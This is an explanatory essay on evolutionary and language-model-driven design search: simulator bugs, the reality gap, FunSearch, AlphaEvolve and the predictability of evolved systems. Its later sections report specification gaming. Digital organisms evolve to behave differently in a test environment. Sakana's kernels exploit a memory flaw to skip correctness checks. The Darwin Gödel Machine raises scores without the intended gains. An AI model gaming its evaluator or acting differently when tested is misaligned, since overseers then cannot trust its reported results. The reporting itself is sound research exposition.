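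Sometimes the missing requirement is one any expert would take for granted. Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system that was twice as good as the two types of design that another optimisation method had identified as probably the best. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring them with a standard geological measure. The maps scored very well, but a specialist immediately rejected them as chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks.

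The designer can add a limit on thickness or a rule about rock layers after somebody notices the problem, but listing every such requirement in advance is harder. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise that before the search starts, designers look for ways a design could score well without doing the intended job, and that they expect several rounds of correction afterwards.

### Errors in the simulator

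When Sims evolved swimmers, the fault was in the simulated physics. His simulator advanced time in small steps and at first used Euler's method, which treats the current speeds and forces as constant until the next step. The resulting error is small for slow movements but large for a body part that reverses direction within a few steps.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how such an error can create energy. Let ω be how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second, and Δt the length of a time step. In reality the energy stays constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by

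1 + (ωΔt)².

If a step lasts 0.01 seconds, the energy of a slow swing with ω = 1 grows by 0.01 per cent in each step. The energy of a fast twitch with ω = 50 grows by 25 per cent in each step, and after ten steps it is more than nine times the original. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the same kind of error helped some of them. They twitched small body parts very quickly, and the false energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

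Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different fault. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the collision code threw the creature into the air. After Sims corrected these errors, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

A shortcut that saves computing time can have the same effect. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force. The robots sank and bounced repeatedly, and the vibration carried them quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum size, changed the calculation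 of the time step and added damping where a robot touched the ground.

In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the plane, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

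The simulator calculated the force on the aircraft when its hook caught the cable, but any force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. Suppose the largest number the computer can store is 65,535. A controller that applies a force of 20,000 gets a moderate stress score. One that applies 65,536 would tear the aircraft apart, but the simulator records a force of 0 and gives it a perfect score. This may explain why the search succeeded so quickly, since applying extreme force doesn't require careful timing.

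Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good for such a hard problem. He found no fault in the evolutionary program, so he looked at the physics. He later proposed using evolutionary search deliberately to find faults in software, and this work helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

Correcting the simulator removes only the errors that somebody has found. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored each arrangement using their model of the forces between atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found low energies by breaking a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

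### Why good simulators still mislead

Even a simulator without any such bug simplifies the world, and selection makes its inaccuracies matter more. Suppose 100 controllers would all earn 50 points on a real robot, but the simulator's score for each is off by a different fixed amount. These errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The controller with the largest error in its favor wins. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the winner will score about 62.5 on average in simulation and 50 on the robot. Testing more candidates makes the winner's expected error larger.

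This is one source of the reality gap, and it may have contributed to the failures of Nolfi's controllers on the real Khepera. Evolving everything on the robot avoids the gap but is slow. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* describes a compromise in which the search runs mostly in simulation and then continues on the robot. It also lists Harvey and colleagues' 1993 suggestions for better simulators: using measurements from the real robot, adding noise to the sensors and motors, and calibrating the result against the robot.

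In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this advice with a detailed simulation of a Khepera robot, using measured values for its infrared and light sensors. They evolved networks to avoid obstacles and seek light. The networks behaved much the same way on the real robot, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

Making a simulator match everything about a robot gets harder as the robot and its surroundings get more complicated. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) instead has the designer decide which features of the world the behaviour should depend on and simulate those reasonably well. Everything else in the simulator varies so much at random from trial to trial that no controller can succeed by relying on it.

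Suppose a robot has to steer away from walls, and every simulated wall gives a sensor reading of exactly 0.80 at a distance of 20 mm. A controller that turns at 0.80 will do well in the simulator but may crash into a real wall that reflects less light. If the simulator instead picks a new value between 0.5 and 1.0 for the 20 mm reading in each trial, that controller fails in many trials. A controller that turns away from the side with the higher reading scores as well as before. The value has to stay the same throughout a trial, because if it changed with every reading, a controller could average the readings and rely on the average.

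Jakobi evolved controllers for two robots in this way. One was the Khepera that had to remember a light when it reached a junction. The other was the Sussex robot on an overhead frame, which had to tell a triangle from a square under very noisy conditions and steer towards the triangle. Jakobi reports that controllers that were reliably good in simulation were extremely robust on both real robots. He later used the method to evolve walking and obstacle avoidance for a robot with sixteen motors, and reported perfect transfer from simulation to the real robot.

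The designer still has to choose the right features. If the simulator gets one of the trusted features wrong, a controller can depend on the error. If the designer randomises a feature that the task needs, the search may find nothing. The method also rules out a design like Thompson's, which used physical effects that he could not have listed.

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) developed a method that does not require the designer to know in advance where the simulator is wrong. They assumed that some of the best gaits in simulation, often the most dynamic ones, would transfer badly. They therefore gave each controller two scores, one for its performance in simulation and one for how closely its real behaviour was expected to match its simulated behaviour. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) call the rule behind the second score the transferability function, which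 takes a description of a solution and estimates how well the simulation represents it.

To get this estimate, the program runs a small number of controllers on the physical robot and measures how far each one departs from its simulation. It uses these measurements to predict the mismatch for all the controllers that it has only simulated. Selection then drops a controller if another one is better on both counts. Suppose the search has produced three gaits:

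| Gait | Speed in simulation | Predicted mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaping | 20 cm/s | 15 | Kept, because it is the fastest |
| Walking | 14 cm/s | 2 | Kept, because it should transfer best |
| Shuffling | 12 cm/s | 5 | Dropped, because walking is better on both counts |

If the search scored only speed, it would concentrate on leaping. With both scores, it also improves gaits that the simulator represents well, and the designer can choose one of those for the robot.

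Koos and colleagues tried this method on a real four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, and the search found efficient gaits that transferred well after only a few tests on the robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) builds on the method to evolve a collection of different walking gaits in a single search. The predicted mismatch between simulator and reality is based on only a few physical tests, so it may be wrong for a gait unlike any the robot has tried. The search may also discard a gait that would work better in reality than in the simulator, because that gait has a large mismatch too.

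### Tests that cover too little

Testing on the physical machine removes the simulator's errors, but the machine can still fail in conditions that the tests did not include. Thompson's tone discriminator began to make mistakes outside its 10-degree temperature range and scored lower on another part of the chip. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, points out that researchers usually assess controllers in one or a few environments, so good performance elsewhere is not guaranteed. It distinguishes coping with conditions close to the tested ones, which many researchers had studied, from coping with conditions that differ more widely.

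Thompson later built the "Evolvatron", a setup he had proposed after his first experiment. Whitley and colleagues describe it as a controlled environment that exposed candidate circuits to a range of conditions as they evolved. When circuits are tested on several chips at different temperatures, a circuit that depends on the peculiarities of one chip does badly on the others, which lowers its overall score.

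In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) evolved another tone discriminator under a range of conditions. This time they also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore, and the evolved circuit used it. The design behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as on the chip, whereas the earlier circuit had never worked in simulation. The new circuit did its job by digital logic alone, although nothing in the encoding required this.

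An engineer would still not have drawn the new circuit. Its signals included many brief extra pulses, which designers normally try to avoid. Thompson suggested that evolution can find circuits that are as reliable as digital logic but fall outside the range of digital designs people use. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the wider conditions, because the new circuit also had a clock available, which the earlier one did not, and the search might have used it even at one temperature on one chip.

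A designer can also run the search again when conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes this approach for space mission electronics, which may have to work below −220 °C or above 470 °C. Existing methods mainly make individual components tougher. Evolvable hardware would instead redesign and reconfigure the circuit during operation, so no single design would need to cope with every temperature. The spacecraft would have to detect a failure and test replacements while far from any engineer.

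More varied tests do not always produce a general solution. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers by testing candidates on only some of the 64 possible inputs. The resulting circuits failed on some of the others, and drawing a new random set of inputs in each generation did not help. They had more success with square roots, provided that the missing inputs affected only the less important digits of the answer. A square-root circuit could be nearly right, whereas a multiplier is faulty if it gets even one input wrong.

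A test can also fail because candidates behave differently in it than they do outside it. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to see how they became more tolerant of mutations without also becoming faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

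Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, as Ofria intended, and then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test did not remove them. In the ordinary environment, where the inputs differed, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the ordinary one. This helped, but speeds continued to rise. Certain tasks let an organism run its code faster, and some organisms evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half of the time had a 50 per cent chance of copying itself slowly enough to pass the test. Afterwards, about half of its kind would do the task and multiply faster. Ofria finally stopped relying on the separate test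 and instead tracked copying speed along each line of descent in the ordinary environment, removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### An evolved antenna in orbit

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed small radio antennas for three satellites. The contractor designed a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound in a spiral around a common axis. Hornby, Lohn and Linden evolved alternatives with two programs. In one, the genotype was a branching set of instructions for building the antenna, and in the other it was a list of numbers. The engineers chose the basic form, a wire, and let the search determine its bends, which produced crooked shapes that looked nothing like the contractor's regular spiral.

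According to SpaceNews, the first design took the computer about ten hours. The team built and tested the best antenna from each program, and both performed better than the contractor's. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues then reported that one of the prototypes was going through flight qualification, the tests that hardware must pass before NASA will launch it.

NASA changed the satellites' orbit, and with it the requirements for the antennas. The evolved antennas had met the original specification, which no longer applied. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* explains that the programs needed only minimal changes to produce new designs. Hornby and colleagues adjusted the fitness function to match the new requirements, and the redesign took less than a month. The comparison with the contractor's antenna therefore applies to the first evolved designs, not to the ones that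 flew.

An antenna is an easier case than a walking robot. Engineers can state most of what they want from it as numbers, such as how strongly it transmits in each direction, so the score can come close to measuring how well it does the real job. The physics of a bent wire is also well understood, and good simulators already existed. The engineers could still have overlooked a requirement, but tests on the ground gave them a chance to find it before launch. An antenna of the new design passed these tests, and the satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006.

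## Does the pattern change when a language model proposes the variations?

Nearly all the searches described so far, including NASA's antenna programs, changed designs at random. Since 2023, several groups have instead used a *large language model* to propose the changes. This is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is code written by people, so the model can propose changes that make sense in a program. The fitness function still scores only what a program does, but the candidates now tend to resemble software that engineers have already written.

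### One round of the search

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, set the pattern. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop that begins with an *archive*, a store of programs and their scores. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks two programs from the archive, favouring high scores and short programs.
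2. It puts them in a prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The lower-scoring program comes first as version 0, then the better one as version 1, and then the heading of an unwritten version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. An automatic evaluator runs the new program. If it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the system discards it. Otherwise it goes into the archive with its score.

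The program's text is the genotype, and what the program does when it runs is the phenotype. The model does not change during the search. FunSearch divides the archive into separate populations to preserve variety. Every four hours, it empties the worse half and restarts each with the best program from a surviving population.

One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large *cap sets* in a grid. The grid has 3^8, or 6,561, points, each with eight coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these points with no three in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. FunSearch found one with 512 points, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs reached that size.

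The researchers had fixed most of the program in advance. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that calculates the priority. The researchers therefore chose how to divide the program into a priority function and a procedure that uses it, and they report that such a skeleton generally improved results.

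In a related problem with 12 coordinates, the evolved function treated the coordinates as four groups of three, which the researchers had not planned. They checked the resulting set and found a matching symmetry. They then searched only for symmetrical sets, which let them tackle larger cases and improve a long-standing bound. The researchers could read this structure in the code, whereas Thompson and Layzell spent years on a circuit of 32 cells without fully explaining it.

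### What the model's proposals make easier

A line of 40 characters drawn from 95 printable symbols has about 10^79 possible forms, almost none of them valid code. Random changes to single characters would nearly always break a program. Genetic programming avoids this by restricting mutation to a set of operations that somebody has to design for each problem. A language model needs no such set and can write a familiar routine in one step.

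Using a language model to propose variations changes which designs appear early. How soon a design appears still depends on the encoding and the current population, but it now also depends on the code in the model's training data and on the prompt. A design that is rare among all possible programs can be a very likely proposal if programmers often use it.

The model can also cross gaps between working designs that stop a random search. It could propose a robot's whole chain of sensing, mapping and planning at once, so the evaluator would never have to score an unfinished version. In principle, this makes the architecture an engineer would usually choose much easier to reach.

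Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that language models have a natural bias towards code with traits of human code, and that traditional genetic programming lacks it. But this is their general observation, and FunSearch also favoured short programs when it chose parents. Either preference could have made its programs easier to read.

### AlphaEvolve and a rule for placing jobs

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can change a whole file of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its prompts contain instructions, earlier programs with their scores, and sometimes research papers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The model usually answers with a list of passages to replace and the new text for each, so one proposal can alter several distant parts of a program together. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while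 FunSearch used about a million.

One of its results is a rule for Google's data centres. When a job arrives, the scheduling system has to choose a machine with enough free processors and memory. A bad choice can fill all of a machine's processors while much of its memory is still free, and no other job can then use that memory. The evolved rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

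where c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and m is the same ratio for memory. The highest score wins. For a job that needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory, some possible machines would score as follows.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 processors, 40 GB | 1 | 0.1 | −11.2 |
| 4 processors, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 processors, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

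The first machine scores badly because the job would take its last processors and leave 36 GB of memory that no other job could use. The terms m/c and c/m produce this result because their sum is smallest when the job uses the same share of both resources.

The job needed unexpectedly little code. Novikov and colleagues call the rule "remarkably simple", yet it beat the one Google was using. Less obviously, it ranks the emptier of two equally balanced machines higher, while best fit, a standard rule for packing problems, ranks the fuller one higher. The scheduler weighs other objectives too, so this ranking does not determine every placement.

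AlphaEvolve developed the rule from the existing one, using a simulator and past workloads. The researchers tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it throughout Google's data centres. Measurements there agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and find faults in it, so the rule is a poor guide to how readable evolved programs usually are.

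### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a program that found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers using 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method at two levels reduces the count for four-by-four tables to 49.

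Saving one multiplication matters because the method can treat blocks of a large table as single entries. For a table with 1,024 rows, it applies at five levels, so it needs 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, about 10 per cent fewer. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not work on blocks. The new method also works for real numbers, but it uses complex numbers in the calculation. One complex multiplication normally takes three or four real ones, so the saving does not carry over directly to tables of real numbers.

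The evolved program is a procedure for finding multiplication methods. It began as a standard optimiser, which starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce an error. After 15 mutations, it also added random noise, sometimes replaced values with random ones, and penalised values far from whole or half numbers. An engineer would recognise the overall plan, with its starting values, error measure and adjustment rule. Most of the surprise came from what the program found and from the particular mixture of additions.

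The model also wrote comments in the code, for example that the noise helps exploration. Such comments make a program easier to follow, but they describe what an addition is meant to do, not its measured effect. To learn whether the addition helps, somebody has to remove it and run the program again.

### Readable and general solutions in 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most of them, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Because the paper reports failures as well as successes, it is better evidence of typical performance than a list of successes alone.

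The programs' readability depended on what the researchers asked for. In *search mode*, each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, so one slow request to the language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates. The evolved programs were hard to interpret, but mathematicians could still study the objects the programs found.

Search mode also produced a division of labour. Early in a run, selection favoured programs that made large improvements to poor solutions, and later it favoured those that made fine adjustments to good ones. Several specialised programs, run in sequence, often produced the final solution. Nobody assigned these stages, but the set-up encouraged them because each new program started from a better solution than the one before it had.

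In *generalizer mode*, a program had to solve a problem for every size, and its score was an average over many sizes. One task was to build small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in grids that wrap around at a prime number p. For three dimensions and primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The result slightly refined the best earlier bound, whose first two terms were the same. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check.

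AlphaEvolve's general constructions were not always simple. For the related problem of Nikodym sets, its first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and got a better result. When they wanted readable programs, it helped to show AlphaEvolve only the solutions for small sizes.

The results can be close to existing work, as the four-dimensional Kakeya construction shows. Outside one three-dimensional part of the space, it was identical to a published construction apart from trivial changes of variable, and inside that part it was fairly similar. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing the published construction. The language model may still have learned related ideas in training, or the problem may lead any good search to a similar construction, and the comparison cannot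 distinguish between these explanations.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. That fits a search whose proposals draw on human code and mathematics. But they wrote this in November 2025 about the models they used. In their tests, a cheap model could not reach the most elaborate Nikodym constructions that a stronger one produced, so this limit may shift as models improve.

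Advice from people also mattered. On a two-dimensional Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve did much better after the researchers told it what size of set was possible, but not how to build one.

### Evaluators still have loopholes

A model that writes sensible code can still produce a program that scores well without doing the job, as GenProg's random repairs did. Georgiev and colleagues saw several forms of this, which they called a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all these points, but it is negative everywhere between them.

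In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to rewrite *kernels*, the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. The company claimed very large speed-ups over standard versions, but outside programmers tested some of the published kernels and could not reproduce the gains. Sakana AI publicly acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers, and began revising its results.

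Reused memory can defeat such a check. Suppose a test runs the old kernel, leaves the correct answer in memory, and then gives the new kernel the same memory for its output. A new kernel that does nothing leaves the correct answer in place, so it passes the test and appears extremely fast.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, also produced versions that raised a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

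A score can mislead if it covers too few cases. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, retested programs for coding contests on cases the search had not seen. Two of the four search systems had better public scores but did worse on the hidden cases in at least 30 per cent of the problems tested. On one problem, the system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden cases, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610.

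Writing a good evaluator is therefore still a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months with AlphaEvolve discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

### How much does selection contribute?

If a language model already proposes good programs, the evolutionary part of the search may matter less. Novikov and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. Results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, which were finding multiplication methods and packing spheres around a central sphere.

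*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tests two methods that do not select parents by score. The simpler one asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best at the end. The other modifies this approach for problems that need repeated improvement. These methods were competitive with the full evolutionary systems.

Both findings can be true, because some problems need a long series of improvements and others do not. Where independent proposals do nearly as well, selection has little time to shape a program, so the program's structure comes mainly from the model.

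Other controlled comparisons measure scores and costs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a system that beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reports another system that, with one language model, scored better than OpenEvolve on seven of eight tasks after both had evaluated the same number of programs. On a circle-packing task, it made about 210 requests to the model, compared with 800 for OpenEvolve, and cost $1.12 instead of $22.51. These comparisons help people choose a system, but they do not show whether the resulting programs are built differently.

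The closest parallel to the evolved robot controllers is a set of programs for landing a simulated spacecraft. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that evolved, readable programs of 59 lines landed it successfully in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for a neural network trained by a standard method, although the programs' average score was lower. The paper covers only this task and notes that the method inherits the language model's biases.

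### Has anyone measured how the programs are built?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how modular these programs are, or how closely they resemble what engineers would write for the same tasks. The closest work, by Pelleriti and colleagues, examined changes to programs rather than the structure of the finished ones. They collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four systems, with 10,672 different programs in all. A language model then sorted every change into one or more of nine types. A researcher labelled 200 of the changes without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed fairly well.

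The most common type of change was adjusting numbers, such as how many times a program repeats a step. Only about a tenth of changes replaced a central part of the program with a different approach, but these were more likely than other changes to raise the score. The type most strongly associated with improvement was adding or removing an outside library, a ready-made module of code written by other people. However, there were only 104 such changes, and this was the only type whose automatic labels proved unreliable.

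To find out how much the later rounds contributed, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numbers, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program equalled or beat the best program of the whole run. So in these runs the useful structure was often present by the middle, and ordinary tuning could have done much of the work of the later search.

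The programs did not swell the way evolved programs often do in genetic programming. On the mathematical problems, the best program was typically about a third longer at the end of a run than at the start, and on the programming contests its length hardly changed. There was still waste, because about 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The runs were also short, at a hundred rounds, and the study did not compare these programs with ones evolved by random mutation.

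A direct measurement could treat each function in a program as a node and each call from one function to another as a link. The score Q would then show whether the functions form clusters. A fair comparison would need programs written by engineers for the same tasks, and programs evolved by random mutation from the same starting point with the same evaluator.

Q would still not measure what each function does. A language model gives functions sensible names, such as "avoid wall", but these are an observer's descriptions and may not match what the functions do, just as Nolfi's modules did not match the behaviours an observer would describe. Testing for functional modules means disabling one function at a time and recording which abilities the program loses. Pelleriti and colleagues have published the full text of their programs, along with software that can remove parts and run the evaluator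 again, so it is now practical both to calculate Q and to run this test.

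## What can be predicted about an evolved system before it is built?

Disabling the parts of a finished program shows how a search built it. An engineer deciding whether to use a search would like to know some of this in advance. How much anyone can know depends on what they are trying to predict.

Someone forecasting the *performance* of Nolfi's arena-clearing robot might predict how many of ten evolved controllers would clear the arena. Forecasting the *kind of structure* might mean predicting whether their modules would match the two phases of the job. Forecasting the *mechanism* would require a prediction like "one module will run the right wheel backwards when an object is within 30 mm".

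Repeated runs measure an evolved system's performance directly, so performance is the easiest property to forecast unless successes are rare. FunSearch, for example, found its record cap set in four of 140 runs. At that rate, a trial of 20 runs has a 56 per cent chance of missing the record.

Predictions about what kind of structure will evolve have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. Clune and colleagues correctly expected that penalizing connections would produce modules. Livingston and colleagues expected their swimming robots to evolve sparser and more modular networks, but they did not. Mechanisms are much harder to predict. Thompson and Layzell could not fully explain their circuit's timing even when they could examine the chip, so nobody could have described it beforehand.

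### The same search fifty times

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment that bears on all three kinds of forecast. The experiment used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 types. The ancestral program had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing.

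A program could run faster by performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled the program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. NAND was the only logic operation among the 26 instructions, and EQU takes at least five NANDs.

The researchers ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs each under identical conditions, changing only the random numbers. They then ran ten more populations with each of the 36 sets of rewards that leave out one or two of the eight simpler functions.

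| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The first row is enough for a useful forecast of performance. If somebody ran another 20 populations with all nine rewards, about nine should evolve EQU, though nobody could say in advance which ones. A range of four to 14 allows for both chance and the uncertainty in the 46 per cent.

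The last row shows how much such a forecast depends on the fitness function. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the pieces from which EQU could develop, and EQU evolved in none of the 50 populations. These populations tested more genotypes on average than those with all nine rewards (21.5 million against 12.2 million), so lack of opportunity does not explain the result. The result is still compatible with EQU evolving this way in almost 6 per cent of populations. If the true rate were r, all 50 populations would fail to evolve it with a probability of (1 − r)^50, which is 5 per cent when r is 5.8 per cent.

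The 23 successes also shared a general structure. In each case, the parent of the first program to perform EQU could do at least four of the simpler functions, and the median was seven. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU needed 35 instructions, and 22 of these were also necessary for simpler functions. Someone who knew how evolution reuses existing parts could have predicted this sharing.

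The details varied far more. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, counting each birth in which the offspring differed from its parent as one step. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough. No single simpler function was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. In three populations, EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it first occurred. One of these mutations disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared.

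The researchers counted the instructions that each program needed for EQU by replacing each instruction in turn with one that did nothing. The counts ranged from 17 to 43. The lowest was a surprise, because the shortest program they had written by hand took 19. They found that the evolved program had some redundant instructions. If two instructions can each do the same job, removing either one has no effect, so neither is counted and the total is only a minimum.

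These rates are for one encoding and one set of conditions. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes later work with Avida in which another change of conditions, letting populations adapt to each other, helped complex traits evolve.

### Does theory rule out prediction?

Lehman and colleagues give a more general reason to expect surprises, citing the well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

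No method can work for every program. Suppose a program F could always correctly predict whether any other program will print "yes". A programmer could then write a program that runs F on its own text and prints "yes" exactly when F predicts that it will not. F would be wrong about this program, so F cannot exist.

This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not good forecasts for a particular program or for most of the programs that people write. Searches like Nolfi's and Thompson's also stop after a fixed number of generations. If the whole search runs on a computer, anyone can find out exactly what it will produce by running a copy with the same random numbers, though there may be no quicker way.

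A system is *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut to predicting its exact state, so finding its state after a million steps means working through all million. Rougher questions about the same system may still have quick answers. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10^25 molecules. Physicists can predict the air's pressure, even though nobody can predict the path of any molecule after a few collisions.

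In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such simplifications in *cellular automata*. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. One automaton, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. The researchers grouped its cells into threes and labelled a group 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups then followed a much simpler rule, under which a group stays at 1 only if it and both neighbouring groups are 1.

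For example, nine 1s in a row make three groups of three. Three steps later, the full rule has removed three cells from each end and left fragments outside. The simple rule leaves out the fragments but correctly predicts that only the middle group survives.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found some simplification of this kind for 240 of the 256 basic rules. Not all of them are informative. For rule 110, which is known to be irreducible, one simplification shows only that a certain five-cell pattern never reappears after the start. The results show that irreducibility does not rule out a useful rough description, but a cellular automaton is not an evolutionary search, so they do not establish that most searches have one.

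The digital organisms are evidence that some searches have a level at which their outcomes can be predicted. The 23 histories all differed in their individual mutations, but the populations were regular enough to forecast whether EQU would appear and whether it would build on simpler functions. The researchers had to run the search to learn this, but they could then say something about the next population before running it.

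### Why past surprises look foreseeable

A surprising design tends to look obvious once somebody has explained it. A reader who has seen the arithmetic for a falling pole may feel that Sims should have expected his creatures to grow tall and topple. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about it and ask them to make allowances for the original experimenters.

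Their collection describes how Carole Knibbe nearly dismissed her own finding. She had helped to build Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes, to study how genes become grouped, but that work was going badly. She told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that the only clear result was a link between mutation rate and the size of both the coding and non-coding parts of the genome, and that this was surely trivial. Duret disagreed. Theory had predicted the link for the coding part, but no model had predicted it for the non-coding part. The conversation led to a new line of research and eventually to a more general mathematical model.

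Hindsight can also make an explanation look stronger than it is. Several explanations fit the robots that spun towards the light, and each sounds sufficient once the result is known. An explanation is more credible if it correctly predicts something new, such as how often spinning would evolve from a different starting point.

Storytelling has the opposite effect, because people remember and repeat the cases that astonished them. Writing down a forecast before the search deals with both problems. Lehman and colleagues claim that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, though even they get comical results when they first try a new simulation. Written forecasts would also test this claim, because if it is true, experienced researchers' forecasts should be more accurate than beginners'.

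### Is surprise universal?

Lehman and colleagues suggest that surprise may be a property of all complex evolving systems, natural or artificial. They offer no formal proof, and a collection of highlights can't show how often surprises occur, but the variety of the anecdotes gives the claim some support. Surprises turned up in robots, circuits, lenses and self-copying programs, so no single kind of software can be responsible.

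It is hard to call surprise a property of evolved systems, because a result that surprises an engineer can seem ordinary to a biologist.

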